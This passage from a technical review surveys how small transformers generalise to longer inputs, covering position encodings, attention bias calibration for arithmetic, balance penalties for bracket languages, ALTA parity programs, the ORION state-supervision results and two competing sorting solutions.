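*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares RoPE with absolute positions in a two-layer transformer that copies the symbol three places back, a task that depends only on position. After training on strings of up to 16 symbols, the RoPE version was still perfect on strings of 48, while the version with absolute positions got 37% of the symbols right. Only a third of the positions in those longer strings had appeared in training, so it was close to guessing on the rest. Beyond the training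 length, the absolute version's attention spread out, while the RoPE version's still peaked three places back.

Other encodings can fail on long inputs too. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studies a one-layer, one-head transformer that simulates a one-bit memory using a linear position encoding. It proves that the transformer can be correct at every length only if the term that multiplies two positions together drops out of the attention score.

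### Copying attention patterns from short numbers to long ones

One way to guide attention is to add a bias to its scores. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) used a fixed penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens. Its language model, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, predicted texts of 2,048 tokens as well as a standard model trained at that length.

Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, took the bias from a trained network instead. They trained transformers on arithmetic with mostly six-digit numbers. An ordinary transformer added six-digit numbers perfectly but got every ten-digit sum wrong. The transformer writes the answer from the last digit to the first, so the input digit it needs moves one place to the left at each step. The high attention weights therefore form a diagonal line on a grid with output digits as rows and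 input digits as columns. In the transformer's attention maps, this line was clear up to the training length and then broke off, which explains the errors on longer numbers.

Their method, attention bias calibration, extends such lines:

1. Train a transformer until it is almost perfect on short numbers, then average its attention scores over a sample of training examples.
2. For each head, average the scores along every diagonal and vertical line of the grid.
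3. Continue the strong lines across a larger grid, and block every cell that lies on none of them.
4. Train a new transformer on the same short numbers, with the resulting biases added to its attention scores.

If d is the average score on the line ℓ through a cell, the bias for that cell is:

$$b_{ij} = \begin{cases} d_\ell - d_{\max} & \text{if the line is strong enough} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

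A bias of −∞ works as a mask, which prevents dispersion by limiting attention to a few digits. A head with no strong lines gets no bias. The second round of training takes 1% to 10% as long as the first.

| Task | Transformer | 6 digits | 10 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding 1 | Calibrated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
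| Addition | RoPE | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition | Calibrated | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Multiplying by one digit | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplying by one digit | Calibrated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RoPE probably fails here because the distance between an output digit and its matching input digits changes at every step, unlike in the copying task. Transformers with the distance penalty of Press and colleagues did not even learn to add six-digit numbers.

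Calibration requires a transformer that has already mastered short inputs, which rules out parity, the task of deciding whether a binary string contains an odd number of 1s. Duan and colleagues trained a transformer to write the running parity after every bit, but this step-level supervision was not enough on its own. The transformer solved 29% of the strings at the training length and 0.3% of those made from ten-digit numbers. They then set an attention window by hand, so that each step could use only the previous output and the input bits around the current one. With the same step targets and training strings of about 20 bits, the transformer solved every string made from 60-digit numbers, or about 200 bits.

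The window was not always enough, because position vectors could still cause errors on longer inputs. For addition, Duan and colleagues interleaved the digits of the two numbers so that matching digits were next to each other. With ordinary position vectors, the accuracy of the transformer with the window fell from 100% at six digits to 0% at ten. When they numbered the positions 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that longer inputs contained no new positions, accuracy was 100% up to 60 digits. With no position information, it was 99.4% at 60 digits.

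These experiments change attention directly through biases, not through a loss on the attention weights. *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020) adds such a loss to language-model training. It penalises the squared difference between a head's attention and a fixed pattern, such as attending to the first token or to full stops, and fades the penalty out as training progresses. The loss was meant to improve ordinary training, not to handle longer inputs. In the chain-of-thought experiments, Huang and colleagues only observed attention, and found that it concentrated on two diagonals, as their theory predicts.

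Several later methods help with longer inputs without specifying where a transformer should attend. The sparse attention of Vasylenko and colleagues scored 96.4% on reversing strings four times the training length, while softmax attention scored 0%. Ordinary training settings also matter. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models on texts of about 2,000 tokens and found that performance on longer texts first rose and then fell during training. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the fall start earlier. Dropout, which randomly sets parts of the network's vectors to zero during training, reduced the fall, especially when applied just before the layers that compute the attention scores and other projections. One model retrained this way made no errors when finding a fact in texts 64 times longer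 than its training texts. These language results may not carry over to algorithms.

### Making matched brackets cancel out

Dyck languages consist of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, so [()] is valid and ([)] is not. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to know the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers that predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of them did not show the expected pattern of attending to that opening bracket. Their attention patterns differed between training runs almost as much as random patterns would.

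Wen and colleagues proved that what matters is a balance condition. A matched pair such as has no influence on which brackets may follow, so its two contributions to the attention output have to cancel. Suppose each pair leaves a small remainder u, and v is the contribution of everything else. After k extra pairs, layer normalisation passes on:

$$\frac{v + k\,u}{\lVert v + k\,u \rVert}$$

As k grows, this approaches the direction of u, and the information about the unmatched bracket in v disappears. If v has length 1 and u has length 0.01, the remainders add up to 0.14 after 14 pairs and to 2.5 after 250. A network can therefore be accurate on strings of 28 symbols and fail on strings of 500. Training on short strings does little to prevent this failure, because near-perfect predictions at length N only require the remainder to be below a bound proportional to 1/N.

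Wen and colleagues turned the condition into a penalty. They put a group of matched brackets p in front of a training string s and penalised any change in the network's predictions T for s:

$$R(s) = \mathbb{E}_p\,\big\lVert T(s \mid p\,s) - T(s) \big\rVert^2$$

The training strings had fewer than 28 symbols, with two types of bracket nested at most four deep. On strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times as long, networks trained with the penalty had smaller remainders and higher accuracy than those trained without it. Wen and colleagues plot results for individual networks but do not give average scores.

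The penalty compares outputs, so it influences attention only indirectly, without specifying a pattern. Even a transformer that attends equally to every symbol can meet the balance condition, and Wen and colleagues prove that such a transformer can handle these languages at any length. A loss that forced attention onto the last unmatched bracket would select one of many valid solutions.

The result is limited because the network in the penalty experiments did not have to count depth on long strings. A fixed code replaced its first layer and gave it each bracket's type and depth. The balance measure also does not fully explain performance on long inputs. When Wen and colleagues trained on unfinished strings, networks with smaller remainders no longer did better on long inputs, although the penalty still improved accuracy.

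Cancelling matched pairs does not solve dispersion. With equal attention on n symbols, the useful part of the output shrinks as 1/n, and Wen and colleagues' theory relies on layer normalisation directly after attention to restore its size. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues studied this effect in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025), using a task in which a transformer lists the symbols missing from its input. They proved that, under a few conditions, if a one-layer network with equal attention separates missing from present symbols by a margin C at lengths 1 and 2, it still separates them at length s, but only by 2C/s. In their experiments, normalising the attention output helped on longer inputs, including strings from a bracket language.

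### Training on the steps of a parity program

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming language, also called ALTA, whose compiler translates a program into transformer weights. Running the program also records every variable before and after each layer. Shaw and colleagues kept the compiled attention layers fixed and trained only the feedforward layers to reproduce these records.

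They wrote three programs for parity. Two pass a running result from left to right, one position per layer. One of these finds the left neighbour by its absolute position, and the other by its relative position. For the input 1, 0, 1, the running results after two layers are 1, 1, 0, and the last one is the answer. The third program counts all the 1s with a single attention head and then looks up whether the count is odd.

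Training used strings of up to 20 bits and testing used 21 to 40.

| Training signal | Longer strings, familiar number of 1s | More 1s than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, left to right, absolute positions | Fails | Fails |
| Steps, left to right, relative positions | Correct | Correct |
| Steps, counting | Correct | Fails |
| Final answers only | Partly correct | Fails |

All three programs are correct at the tested lengths and supplied complete traces, but training on only one set of traces produced a rule that works on longer strings. The first program needs vectors for positions 21 to 40, which training never updates. The counting program needs a separate rule for each count, and no training string covers 21 ones.

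Shaw and colleagues could predict these results without training a network. They deleted every rule, and every condition within a rule, that made no difference on the training strings, then ran the reduced programs on longer strings. These programs failed in the same places as the trained networks. This offers a way to check whether a set of steps is worth supervising.

The networks trained on answers alone behaved like the counting program, even when they had enough layers to learn the left-to-right rule. Training therefore favoured the program that needs the fewest layers, even though that program needs 31 rules in its reduced form and the relative left-to-right program needs only 7. Step-level supervision led to a better solution here than training on answers did, but the network already had the right attention.

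### Exact states need positions that extend

*ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) tested position encoding and state supervision separately and together. In its Folding task, a program folds a sheet of paper several times and then punches holes through it, and the transformer has to name all the cells with a hole. In GridShift, a program shifts the rows and columns of a grid. ORION supervises the states by adding outputs to the transformer that predict the exact state of the sheet or grid after each operation. It sets no targets for attention.

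Training programs had one to four operations on sheets or grids of size 4 or 6. The table gives the share of completely correct answers.

| Test | Absolute | Absolute, states supervised | RoPE | RoPE, states supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, as in training | 97.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Folding, 5–8 operations | 2.1% | 2.6% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| Folding, size 8 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
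| GridShift, 5–8 operations | 9.3% | 6.3% | 57.5% | 59.8% |
| GridShift, size 8 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 30.9% | 30.8% |

In Gokul and Meher's table, RoPE alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement on longer Folding programs, and state supervision alone has almost no effect, although their abstract attributes the 66.7% result to state supervision. A program with more operations is also a longer string, so with absolute positions the later operations occupy positions whose vectors were never trained. In a separate test with less training, accuracy at five folds was already below 5% with absolute positions, but above 83% with both RoPE versions.

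Supervision did help somewhat in the largest model, which had 26 million parameters. On longer Folding programs, RoPE alone reached 54.6% and RoPE with supervision reached 62.8%, with a gain in all five training runs. The two smaller models gained less than half a percentage point.

Supervising the states also made the hidden vectors more regular but did not improve the answers. Relative to their normal spread, the vectors moved 1.18 units per operation in the ordinary network and 0.45 in the supervised network with absolute positions. The supervised network still failed on longer programs, and steadier hidden vectors help little if the transformer can no longer read the right operation.

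Gokul and Meher argue that the exact form of the targets matters, because the full model did much better than five control networks whose targets were random, shuffled, otherwise altered or absent. However, the controls all used absolute positions, while the full model used RoPE. On larger GridShift grids with longer programs, the network with the correct targets and absolute positions scored 3.8%, within the controls' range of 3.4% to 5.2%, so the comparison does not show an advantage for exact targets.

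No version generalised to larger sheets or grids. One likely reason is that the transformer reads the size as a single symbol, and the symbol for size 8 never occurred in training.

### Two ways to sort, one of which fails on longer lists

If several rules fit the training data, a transformer may learn a different one each time it is trained. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, with one attention head per layer and no position information. All of them sorted lists of that length perfectly. When the researchers switched off the second attention layer, some transformers still sorted perfectly, while the others got almost no list right.

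The first group has what Gatmiry and colleagues call a single-stage solution. To find the number that follows 50 in a list containing 53, 57 and 90, the first attention layer attends mostly to 53 and partly to 57. Later layers appear to pick the right number from this mixture. On average, 3.6 numbers receive an attention weight above 0.04.

In a two-stage solution, both attention layers take part, each attending to only about 1.5 numbers on average. The first layer can narrow the second layer's search. For example, if the current number is 50 and the first layer attends to 57, the second layer searches mainly between the two. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to a number of their choice. The second layer's attention then usually peaked between the current number and the chosen one. Without this intervention, the second layer picked the correct next number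 about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

The two-stage transformers sorted longer lists almost perfectly, but the single-stage ones did not. They differed on lists with numbers close together, such as 50, 51, 52 and 53 in mixed order, which are rare in training but common among longer lists. In the extreme case, a list of 256 different numbers between 1 and 256 contains every number, so all the gaps in the sorted list are 1. Single-stage transformers failed on runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists. Two-stage transformers handled these runs, usually with the first layer alone, and relied on the second layer when gaps were large. At eight times the training length, the first layer gave noticeable weight to 3.1 numbers in the two-stage transformers and 8.7 in the single-stage ones.

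This connects two earlier observations by Yan and colleagues, that their ordinary transformer confused close numbers and that its attention became less sharp on long lists. Confusing close numbers can cause most of the errors on longer lists even if it barely affects training accuracy.

A transformer's random starting weights determined which solution it learned. When both layers started with weights of the same scale, 26 of 100 transformers learned the two-stage solution. All 100 learned it when the scale of the second layer's starting weights was raised by 30%, and none did when the first layer's was raised by 20%.

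Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same design on a related task, finding the minimum of 16 numbers, which could include repeats. Here the single-stage transformers did better on longer lists. The two-stage ones failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which again happens more often in longer lists, and this affected accuracy on long lists more than repeated numbers did. The two-stage transformers handled repeats better, possibly because the extra layer helps keep the minimum's attention score far enough above those of many copies of the second-smallest number.

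### Could attention targets select the better solution?

Gatmiry and colleagues observed attention in trained networks and altered it to test their explanation, but they did not train with attention targets. Their results suggest that such targets might steer more transformers towards the two-stage solution. The single-stage and two-stage solutions both sort perfectly at the training length, so a loss on the answers cannot distinguish them. In single-stage transformers, however, the second layer almost never attends to the number that the network outputs next. A loss that rewards the second layer for attending to the correct next number would penalise this from the start of training.

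Supervising attention would not guarantee that a transformer learns the intended solution, because the model could meet the attention target in its second layer and still take its answer from the first. Whoever sets the target would also have to know which solution to aim for. On minimum-finding, a target that makes the model use its second layer could produce the solution that does worse on long lists.

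For sorting, a simpler remedy is also available, which is to give each layer two attention heads instead of one. When Gatmiry and colleagues did this, every transformer was single-stage, and all of them sorted longer lists correctly. Even one-layer transformers did so without guidance for their attention.
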